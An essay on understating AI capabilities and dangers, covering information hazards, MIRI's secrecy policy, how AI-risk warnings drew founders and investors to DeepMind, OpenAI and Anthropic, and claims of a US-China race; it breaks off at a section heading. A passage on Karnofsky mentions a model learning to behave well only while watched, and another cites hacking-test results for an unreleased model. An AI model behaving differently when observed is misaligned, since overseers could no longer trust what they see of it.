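# Understating AI capabilities and dangers to avoid fuelling races or attracting bad actors

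## What it means to understate AI, and the two fears behind it

Someone understates AI when they leave an audience with a lower estimate of its capabilities or dangers than their own. People do this for many reasons, including ordinary ones such as avoiding a lawsuit. Some people who take AI very seriously have a less familiar reason. They worry that a full account would push competitors to build faster or give ideas to someone who wants to do harm.

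By December 2026 there is a good deal to understate. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. The leading companies have stronger, unreleased models.

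### Five ways of saying less

Larkfield is an invented frontier developer, meaning a company that builds some of the most capable models of its time. It trains a new model, sets it to work on the company's own research, and finds that the research now goes twice as fast. The usual name for this is AI R&D acceleration, the degree to which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Larkfield now has to decide what to tell everyone else.

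It could announce the doubling but withhold the technical details, such as how it trained the model and which research tasks it handed over. This is the mildest case, and some withholding like this hardly counts as understatement. Readers still learn the main fact, and their estimate is too low only if the details would have raised it.

Redaction with notice goes a step further. Larkfield publishes a report on its research, blacks out the speed-up figure and says that it has done so. Anthropic, a real frontier developer, did much the same with evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research. Readers of Larkfield's report don't learn that the figure is two, but they know it exists and can ask who has seen it.

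Silence leaves no such mark. Larkfield releases the model with the usual test scores and never mentions research speed, and outsiders go on assuming last year's pace. (Redaction without notice comes to much the same thing.)

A company can also understate its progress by hedging. Suppose Larkfield's staff believe the speed-up is between 1.5 and 2.5, with 2 as their best guess, and the company announces a speed-up of "at least 1.5 times". The announcement is true, but anyone who plans around 1.5 expects Larkfield to get through eighteen months of old-pace work in the coming year, while its own staff expect twenty-four. Because of the number the company chose to announce, outsiders fall another half a year of progress behind the staff's estimate every year.

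Finally, Larkfield could state that the model has not changed the pace of its research. That would be a lie, and this is the only one of the five options that requires a false statement.

This ranking is based on how actively the speaker produces the mistaken estimate. It is rough, because silence towards a regulator who is entitled to an answer can do more damage than a hedged remark in an interview.

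### Who knows enough to understate

The question of whether to understate AI's capabilities and dangers arises only for people who know more about them than their audience does. Developers know the most, because they run their models before anyone else can. Outside evaluators may also see internal figures, but often under an agreement that lets the developer decide what they can publish, so their reports can understate what they found because of the developer's choice. Safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under human control, sometimes find a method or a weakness before the rest of the field. Officials receive confidential information from companies and may also have intelligence about foreign projects.

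Understatement depends on the audience as much as the speaker. Larkfield can brief a minister fully and, on the same day, understate AI's capabilities and dangers to the public.

### Rivals and bad actors

The fear about rivals is that candour will fuel a race, a contest in which developers or states give up precautions for speed because each wants to be first. People with this fear expect that if Larkfield announces its doubling, other developers and states will learn that a doubling is possible, conclude that they are behind, and spend more or test less to catch up.

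The fear about bad actors concerns a different audience, which is any person, group or state that would use a dangerous capability to do harm. Such people need to learn that an existing frontier model would help them, and with what, but they don't need to build one.

These two fears are reasons to keep quiet about different things. Larkfield's doubled research speed would matter a great deal to a rival laboratory but hardly at all to a would-be poisoner. The poisoner would benefit from learning that a chatbot gives good advice on preparing a toxin, while the rival could have found out as much by testing its own chatbot. So anyone who argues for withholding information should be able to say whom they want to withhold it from.

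The risk of sharing information also depends on how skilled the feared audience is. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that when the likely bad actors in biology are few and highly sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered facts widely, since those actors probably know them already and defenders benefit. Publicising even an easy insight is risky when the likely bad actors are many and unskilled, because a lot of them would never have reached it alone. For AI, this suggests that rival laboratories are often the safer audience for a general idea, because they employ people who have probably thought of it. Lewis and colleagues also warn that both openness and secrecy can backfire. American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme, while secrecy can leave well-meaning people unable to respond to a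 threat.

### Bostrom's information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for these worries comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as any risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone cause it. The paper lists many types, four of which bear on what people say about AI.

- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, an example is the file of numbers that makes up a finished model with a talent for breaking into computers.
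- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. An example is the remark that a certain style of training makes models much better at research.
- An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing people to them. An example is a speech that lists which freely available AI tools would help a poisoner most.
- A signalling hazard lies in what a statement reveals about whoever makes it. An example is a developer's warning that its new model is too dangerous to release, from which investors and rivals conclude that the company is ahead.

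In his discussion of idea hazards, Bostrom notes that demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, sometimes makes others more likely to try to repeat it. Larkfield's doubling is such a demonstration. A rival who hears the figure has reason to believe that searching for a method would be worthwhile, even though the figure doesn't reveal one.

This explains why people who worry about rivals tend to drift towards the more severe forms of understatement. Withholding technical details deals with the data hazard but not the idea hazard. To deal with both, Larkfield would have to hide the doubling itself by staying silent, hedging or lying. Redaction with notice doesn't solve the problem either because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

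People who invoke the concept sometimes forget its limits. It covers only true information, so a company that boasts of abilities its model lacks creates no information hazard, though the boast may speed up its rivals just as much. Bostrom also set out only to list the ways in which knowledge can do harm, expressly leaving aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. His typology can show that a disclosure might hurt someone, but he doesn't try to settle whether to withhold it.

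### Capabilities and dangers

A capability is something a system can do, and a danger is a harm that could follow. Understating one often understates the other. Suppose a model can break into a bank's network without human help, but its developer says it can "assist security staff with routine checks". Rival developers will then underrate the model's skill, and the bank will underrate its own exposure. Many of the dangers that worry people are capabilities in the wrong hands or out of anyone's control. Larkfield's doubled research speed would appeal to an investor, but it would also worry someone who fears that AI will improve faster than people can check it.

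Still, a speaker can sometimes separate capabilities from dangers. Salespeople do this when they praise what a product can do and leave out the harm. In *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) proposes something close to the reverse. Ruthenis uses "exfohazard" for information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it. Ruthenis argues that if researchers learn to make a very powerful AI pursue a chosen goal, the method would work for any goal, so whoever controlled the AI could impose their own values on the future. Governments and voters who understood this would try to get their own values in, and Ruthenis thinks the result could be worse than extinction. Ruthenis therefore recommends giving politicians and the public a "more opaque model of AI Risk", in which building more capable systems leads to bad outcomes, without saying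 much about why or mentioning the power that controlling such a system could bring.

This is a subtle kind of understatement, because the audience may end up as alarmed as the speaker while missing the danger the speaker fears most. It also raises the question of who then gets to decide. Ruthenis thinks the decision should fall to a small group of altruistic, philosophically educated people, probably from Ruthenis's own community, and admits to feeling like a supervillain for saying so. A reader who doesn't already trust that group has little reason to accept the plan.

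### From closed research to publishing nothing

The best-known early attempt to act on such worries came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that most results would now stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme response it had yet seen to the question of how open AI research should be.

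Part of Soares' reasoning was that nobody can tell in advance what an insight will lead to. Interval arithmetic, a way of computing with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not have sped up anyone's AI. Probability theory doesn't sort photographs by itself, but it guided the people who invented the systems that do. MIRI hoped to find clearer concepts for thinking about alignment and could not know whether they would also speed up AI, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

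The other part was psychological. Researchers at the institute reported flinching away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and thinking more freely in closed retreats where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room. These reports came from people who were already inclined towards the policy, however. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and the institute expected to face most of these difficulties in full.

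This was a mild form of understatement. MIRI kept its methods to itself but did not play down the danger, and the same post called advanced AI a likely cause of existential catastrophe. The strategy of secrecy did not last. By December 2020, Soares judged that the research push had "largely failed". *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* repeats that verdict, and in it the institute's chief executive describes a turn in 2023 towards policy work and public communication, with honesty as "a good default". This evidence does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since MIRI thought that the field's openly published work had made little progress either. People may also exaggerate how much the institute hid. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee wrote that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason it had published no complete list of its outputs and spending.

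Meanwhile the idea had spread. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists a September 2020 call for an AI policy on such hazards. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which mainly covers information that might bring forward human-level AI.

The most sweeping version came from Tamsin Leake, head of research at Orthogonal, an alignment theory group. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argues that building a superintelligence that shares human goals is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. Because all of them can use a published idea, Leake thinks researchers should publish only ideas that help alignment more than they help everyone else, and that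 almost none do. This applies even if the effect is small or the idea is already public, since publishing can draw more attention to a known idea (Bostrom's attention hazard). Leake says researchers should share their ideas only in private with people they trust and, since no good channel for that exists, should mostly keep them to themselves.

The imbalance is real, but the conclusion follows only if a typical idea from an alignment researcher is worth something to a large laboratory, which is doubtful. Machine learning has plenty of ideas, most of which fail. Knowledge of which ones work is scarce, and getting it usually takes experiments. But a small field that stops exchanging criticism loses something it can't easily replace. Even the benefit that Soares reported would disappear, because it came from talking freely in a closed room, and Leake's advice would leave most researchers with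 nowhere to do that.

In a separate comment, Leake more tentatively ("I think (not sure!)") extended the argument from research to the general public. Some people who hear that AI is powerful will want to build it, and others will be frightened. The frightened have to stop every builder, because one sufficiently capable builder is enough to cause a catastrophe. If nobody spreads the word, most people who know that AI is powerful will have worked it out for themselves, and Leake expects them to be more careful.

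Now that AI has a billion users, that choice has largely gone. Insiders can now keep from the public only what the unreleased models can do and figures like Larkfield's. The asymmetry between builders and the frightened might still hold for this information, but that depends on whether hearing that AI was powerful led anyone to build it who would otherwise have left it alone.

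## Did warnings about AI draw in founders and money?

Some founders and early funders of today's leading AI companies got involved after hearing that AI might be catastrophic, and a few had issued such warnings themselves. This is the most direct evidence for the fear that warnings attract rivals. But they may have had other reasons to get involved, and someone else may have been about to build the same technology anyway.

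### How half a warning gets through

In a January 2023 essay on spreading messages about AI, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how a warning might backfire. He imagines trying to get a friend to care about the risk by arguing that AI could become enormously powerful within the friend's lifetime and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without believing that AI could become so powerful, so Karnofsky starts there. But that claim is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts it before the danger has sunk in. The friend then decides that people or countries they like had better build powerful AI before anyone else does, and sets out to help them.

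Karnofsky would say that the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main concern is who builds powerful AI first. He had hoped to convey the caution frame, in which the main concern is that nobody builds it carelessly, because everyone could lose. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone in the caution frame might discourage investors from funding AI research, while someone in the competition frame might raise money for the company they trust most.

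In an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky gives several reasons why people overrate the competition frame. They find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to prevent a disaster nobody intended, and they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company is also exciting and pays well. And people fear falling behind a frightening rival more easily than they fear an AI with its own goals, which sounds like something from a film. Karnofsky takes both the competition and caution frames seriously and notes that they can combine, since someone who cares mainly about caution might still hurry now in the hope of gaining a lead large enough to slow down later.

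He thinks it is risky to tell people only that powerful AI is important and may be coming soon. He thinks it is also risky to say that AI is dangerous while explaining little about how, or while covering just the risks that are easiest to understand. Calling AI dangerous tends to suggest that it is powerful, so this message can also prompt people to build it. The deeper worry is that a model might learn to behave well only while someone is watching. If companies train the visible misbehaviour out of their models, a listener who never understood that worry may decide too soon that the problem has gone away.

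Karnofsky's remedy is to explain more, and especially to explain that a misaligned AI could harm whoever built it, because that gives even selfish people a reason not to rush.

Karnofsky says he has seen his story play out in "multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them. He doesn't think raising awareness has done net harm, though he acknowledges that someone could argue it has, by increasing investment in AI. He thinks a world without the warnings might have more time left but almost nobody aware of the risk or working on it, and that this would be worse. Karnofsky has a stake in the question, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in its early years, partly to gain a say in its decisions at the time.

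### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind, which started in 2010 and now belongs to Google, is the oldest of the leading AI laboratories. A *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm summarises Sebastian Mallaby's account of its history in *The Infinity Machine*. According to the review, the co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to look for money, and Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for people who expected superhuman AI. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute that became MIRI and one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer.

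Yudkowsky, who is famous for his warnings about AI, helped to start the company that started the race, but it is less clear that his warnings had much to do with it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with a profound influence on Thiel's early AI investments, but also recalls that Yudkowsky began as an advocate of speeding up "the singularity". Thiel also had his own reasons to invest. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. Yudkowsky demonstrably supplied an introduction and years of talk about how much AI might matter.

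The introduction may still have made a difference, because hardly anyone else wanted to fund such a company in 2010. That soon changed. According to the same review, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, though the reviewer finds the second reason bizarre. Suppose, for illustration, that without Yudkowsky, DeepMind would have been equally likely to find a backer at once or only in late 2012. The introduction would then have brought the company forward by about a year on average, and AI as a whole by less, because other people were also working on it.

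Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI, also invested in DeepMind. He did not join the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. DeepMind kept running short of money, and in 2014 it was sold to Google.

### OpenAI's founders had heard the whole warning

That sale gave the next founders their reason to act. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

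The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence than anything either man has said since, because Altman wrote it privately, years before they had a case to argue.

Altman and Musk both knew about the warnings. They had read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on how a machine far cleverer than people could escape their control. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In the same exchange, which appears in The Verge's list of trial exhibits, Altman said he wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter calling for regulation. In November, in an email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

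An email from January 2016 shows how well OpenAI's founders understood the problem. Someone had written to Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, restated the worry that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's conclusion that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

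OpenAI's founders accepted both that AI is powerful and that it is dangerous, whereas Karnofsky's friend hears only the first part. But they also believed that nobody could stop AI and that Google was the wrong company to have it, and these beliefs led them to compete. Karnofsky's remedy, a fuller account of the danger, would have told them little they didn't know. They lacked a reason to think that stopping or slowing down was possible.

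Competition got worse almost as soon as OpenAI existed. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a billion dollars of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to pay whatever the best people cost.

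By 2017 the founders were raising the same questions about each other that they had raised about Google. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that the planned structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most things.) Musk left and later founded a competitor, xAI.

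Musk now regrets the effect of backing OpenAI, if not exactly the decision. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports him saying in an interview that it sped up the race and had consequences he never anticipated, including Anthropic's later split from OpenAI. His lawsuit against Altman and Brockman did not settle the history, because in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case on that ground. Adi Robertson, who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes him as saying that he would have created a nonprofit like OpenAI with or without the two men. If so, no conversation with Altman was decisive. But Musk said this while suing them, and he had an interest in presenting the idea as his own.

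### Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky

People who want quieter warnings often cite a post from 3 February 2023 in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman's reasons, in the text Smoking Robot reproduces, were that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

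Altman may have meant this partly as a jab. Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him two months earlier, and Smoking Robot treats the post as retaliation. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted article, adds that Altman thought Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, and that the whole thing could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky didn't see OpenAI as a success for his ideas, and has described crying alone at night after its creation.

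The claim about DeepMind has good support, since The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Hagey and the Millicosm *Book Review* all credit Yudkowsky with helping to connect the company's founders to their first backer. The claim about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word. In his email of May 2015, Altman gives Google as the reason to act and doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Both accounts could be true if Yudkowsky's writing helped persuade Altman that superhuman AI was possible and Google's lead then persuaded him to hurry.

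Even on that reading, fear was only part of what Altman had absorbed. NonZero Newsletter describes a 2015 blog post in which he worried that a superintelligence might discard the human species, but also hoped that one could help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers". Anyone who explains why superintelligence would be dangerous has to explain what it could do, and some listeners will want those capabilities.

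### Anthropic and its worried investors

In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left and started Anthropic. Musk, who is friendlier to them than to Altman, says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Anthropic's early investors included Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, all of whom belonged to social circles that took AI risk seriously.

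Anthropic is the clearest case of warnings drawing in money, but again Karnofsky's story doesn't fit it very well. Tallinn still had the danger in mind when he invested. He wanted careful people to lead AI development, and he has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. By April 2023 he doubted that it had worked. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he still rated Anthropic as the most safety-conscious of the leading developers and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier. But he thought the technology was moving so quickly that even conscientious companies could no longer control it.

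Critics of Tallinn and Moskovitz say that they made it easier for Anthropic to start up and helped add another strong competitor. Tallinn answers that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he thinks venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they did other OpenAI offshoots. He is probably right about the money. His answer is weaker on whether the company would have existed at all, because people who thought AI harmless would have had less reason to leave OpenAI and start a safer version of it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began by intending to put safety and the public good first, and that this is now giving way to an arms race for market share.

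### Is the talk of doom marketing?

Many sceptics think all this takes the founders far too seriously. They believe a company that says its product could end the world is mainly telling investors that the product is very powerful.

They could point to Anthropic, which in spring 2026 announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too risky for general release. Anthropic published striking figures on how well the model could hack while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In one test, Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time. But the test used a version of Firefox without some of its normal defences, and almost all the successes relied on two bugs that had already been fixed in the real browser. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic reported both numbers, but at least one prominent commentator repeated only the higher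 one.

In testimony to Canadian MPs, recorded on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that warnings about AI are a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because people in his field had worried about human extinction for decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he described them as desperate. In his account, they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they would like somebody to defuse the race but generally don't believe anyone can. Krueger thinks they are wrong about that, because governments could restrict the computer chips that everyone needs. He also thinks that some want the money, and that a few would like AI to replace humanity.

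Krueger's chronology shows that the companies did not invent the worry about AI. Altman's 2015 emails also suggest this, since he had no product to sell and was writing to one person. But neither source is evidence of how marketing departments use the worry in 2026, and a company can profit from a belief it sincerely holds.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, though a critic of the AI companies, supports Krueger's view that they are sincere. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he thinks the companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and wants the government to rein them in. He grants that commercial pressure may play a part, for example when OpenAI wants good results before selling shares. But the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that their commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their recklessness.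 He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

The sceptics and the people who want quieter warnings both think that talk of catastrophe makes AI look powerful and brings in money. They disagree about whether anyone intends this, but investors' money speeds up development just as much either way. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the talk does bring in money.

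### What investors could see for themselves

OpenAI's early years suggest that talk of danger wasn't enough to raise the money it needed. Its founders had a frightening story about AI, a noble mission and famous backers. But according to a tribute to Altman in TIME, he couldn't raise enough for a nonprofit, so he turned to a "capped-profit" structure, which let investors earn a return up to a limit. The mission attracted talented staff, but the larger sums came when investors could hope to profit.

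Published results gave investors firmer evidence to go on. The most important were probably the scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink predictably as developers give it more data, computing power and internal connections. They matter for funding because they let a developer estimate what a larger budget will buy. Although DeepMind's founders had been convinced since 2010 that AI would transform the world, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, the company underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

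The software developer Simon Willison recalls that the announcement of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was low-key. Altman called it a research release and an early demo with "a lot of limitations", which was, if anything, an understatement. Within months, according to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had popularised generative AI and greatly accelerated its development. Rivals could try it themselves, so they didn't need Altman to tell them it was impressive.

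In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison quotes from the trial exhibits, Altman argued that releasing a model would discourage others from putting out similarly powerful ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". But the following year brought a rush of new funding. Few people were better placed to judge, which should make anyone who decides whether to speak based on the likely effect on rivals less confident in their predictions.

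By 2026 the companies also had revenue to show, so investors had little need of essays about superintelligence to interest them in AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of December 2025 to $30 billion about three months later. Fortune reported in February that the company had raised another $30 billion from investors.

Essays can still attract money, though. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI within a few years and warned of a contest with China. Fortune (2025) reports that he went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund while technology executives, investors and policymakers treated him as "a kind of prophet of the AI age". Several former colleagues think he repackaged hype as an investment pitch. This is a very direct link between claims and money.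 But a hedge fund mostly buys shares from other investors, so only some of that money, if any, ends up paying for AI research. By 2024 his backers could also check his claims against products they were using themselves.

### What a handful of founders can't show

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring how AI funding responds to warnings. Such a study would be hard to do because warnings tend to coincide with new AI results. The best-known public warning of 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. If investment jumped that spring, a researcher would struggle to separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's.

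The founding stories can't show whether warnings create more builders than they put off, partly because they include only people who built something. Somebody who read Yudkowsky, was frightened and chose another career doesn't appear in a history of DeepMind. We know by chance of a few people who held back. Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the same circles, says he declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. Musk says that for a long time he declined to take part in AI himself. A proper comparison would require counting everyone who heard the warnings, and nobody has a list of those people.

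The stories also aren't independent. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the four companies, counting xAI, may amount to little more than one case. If Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel was decisive, it was partly responsible for everything that followed. But most of the apparent evidence that warnings lead people to build AI disappears if DeepMind would have found another backer within months.

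Even people who agree that OpenAI sped up AI development disagree about how much. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that its work had shortened the time left for safety research. He noted that a forecasting site had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. One of his readers doubted that OpenAI had brought anything forward by more than a year. Estimates of how much harm each month of acceleration does, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's, don't settle this disagreement because they take the amount of acceleration as given.

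I would guess from this record that warnings and the people who gave them mattered most before about 2015, when few people believed in powerful AI and a single introduction could launch a company.

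## Did claims about AI's power push states to compete?

Governments became interested in AI later than the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did. Founders who hear that AI will be powerful wonder whether to build it, while officials wonder who else is building it, because a state's security depends on its strength relative to its rivals. An official may therefore take "whoever builds this first will dominate" as a reason to hurry, even if the speaker meant it as a warning.

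### How a claim about AI becomes a security matter

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. If AI gives the first country to build it such an advantage, the second country may lose its independence, whereas it would still gain if AI merely made countries richer.

Jacob Helberg made a similar argument in November 2024, when he was a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He told Reuters (Martina and Tong 2024) that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". The history alone would be a reason to invest in AI, and the claim that China is racing makes it a reason to do so quickly.

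An AI race can spread through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One state arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of their capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same technology and disagree about who is ahead. Because they can't measure a rival's progress well, they are likely to give more weight to what it announces.

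Announcements by China and the United States each seem to have pushed the other to compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing the AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 the US government published an AI Action Plan whose first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai at the time, Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, heard a Chinese participant say that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it is what the security dilemma predicts.

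### Race talk without a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger distinct from racing itself. They observed that such talk was becoming more common, sometimes about weapons and sometimes about AI in general. They granted that it reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing its ambitions. But the talk can do harm even where it is wrong, because someone who believes in a race will see a safety test as a delay and a foreign colleague as an opponent. If enough people act on this belief, the other side has to respond, and a race begins.

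*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) applies the argument to research, where a team in a hurry starts to see ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, made a similar point about governments in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She said that because no one knows where the finish line is, the only rule left for leaders who believe in the race is to keep going and help nobody else.

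Politicians use race talk to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have required safety tests on powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The effect of this talk is less clear. A senator who dislikes regulation would probably have opposed these rules even without competition from China, and investors who paid for the website had money at stake. Race talk may have persuaded people who were undecided, but nobody has shown how many there were.

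Voters, at least, don't seem to be demanding a race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In this kind of experiment, researchers show people invented policies whose features vary at random, and infer from their choices which features matter to them. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. In general, people put safety ahead of innovation and preferred international governance to national, across countries with very different political systems. However, the researchers varied the risks and benefits of AI, so they didn't test how people respond to claims that their country is in a race. To test that, they would have to tell a random half of respondents that a rival country was ahead, and see whether this made them keener on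 speed.

### Is China racing?

In a 2025 paper quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than he had with Cave seven years earlier. He argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, he wrote, and the stronger versions of this story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

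He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence on China in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of heavy state investment in a single project to build it. The leaders wanted factories, hospitals and small businesses to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. The state was also working on rules for AI and calling for international cooperation on its risks.

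Little had changed by May 2026, when Transformer published its article. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, did not mention AGI. The country's new Five-Year Plan did, but promised only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project on the scale of the leading American laboratories would require. This may be the strongest evidence, since a government can leave a secret project out of its published plans far more easily than it can hide a large share of the country's chips.

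Some evidence suggests that there is a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh may partly mean different things by "race", because two states can compete hard over AI in industry and weapons without either trying to build AGI first.

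The sources for the sceptical view also overlap. The Transformer article draws on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should count as roughly one source. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, also concluded that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

Many of the claims that pushed the United States to compete may have been false claims about a rival, which took no special knowledge of AI to make. According to a New Yorker report repeated by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The pitch would have been no weaker if OpenAI had kept quiet about its own research that year.

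### From worries about misuse to export controls

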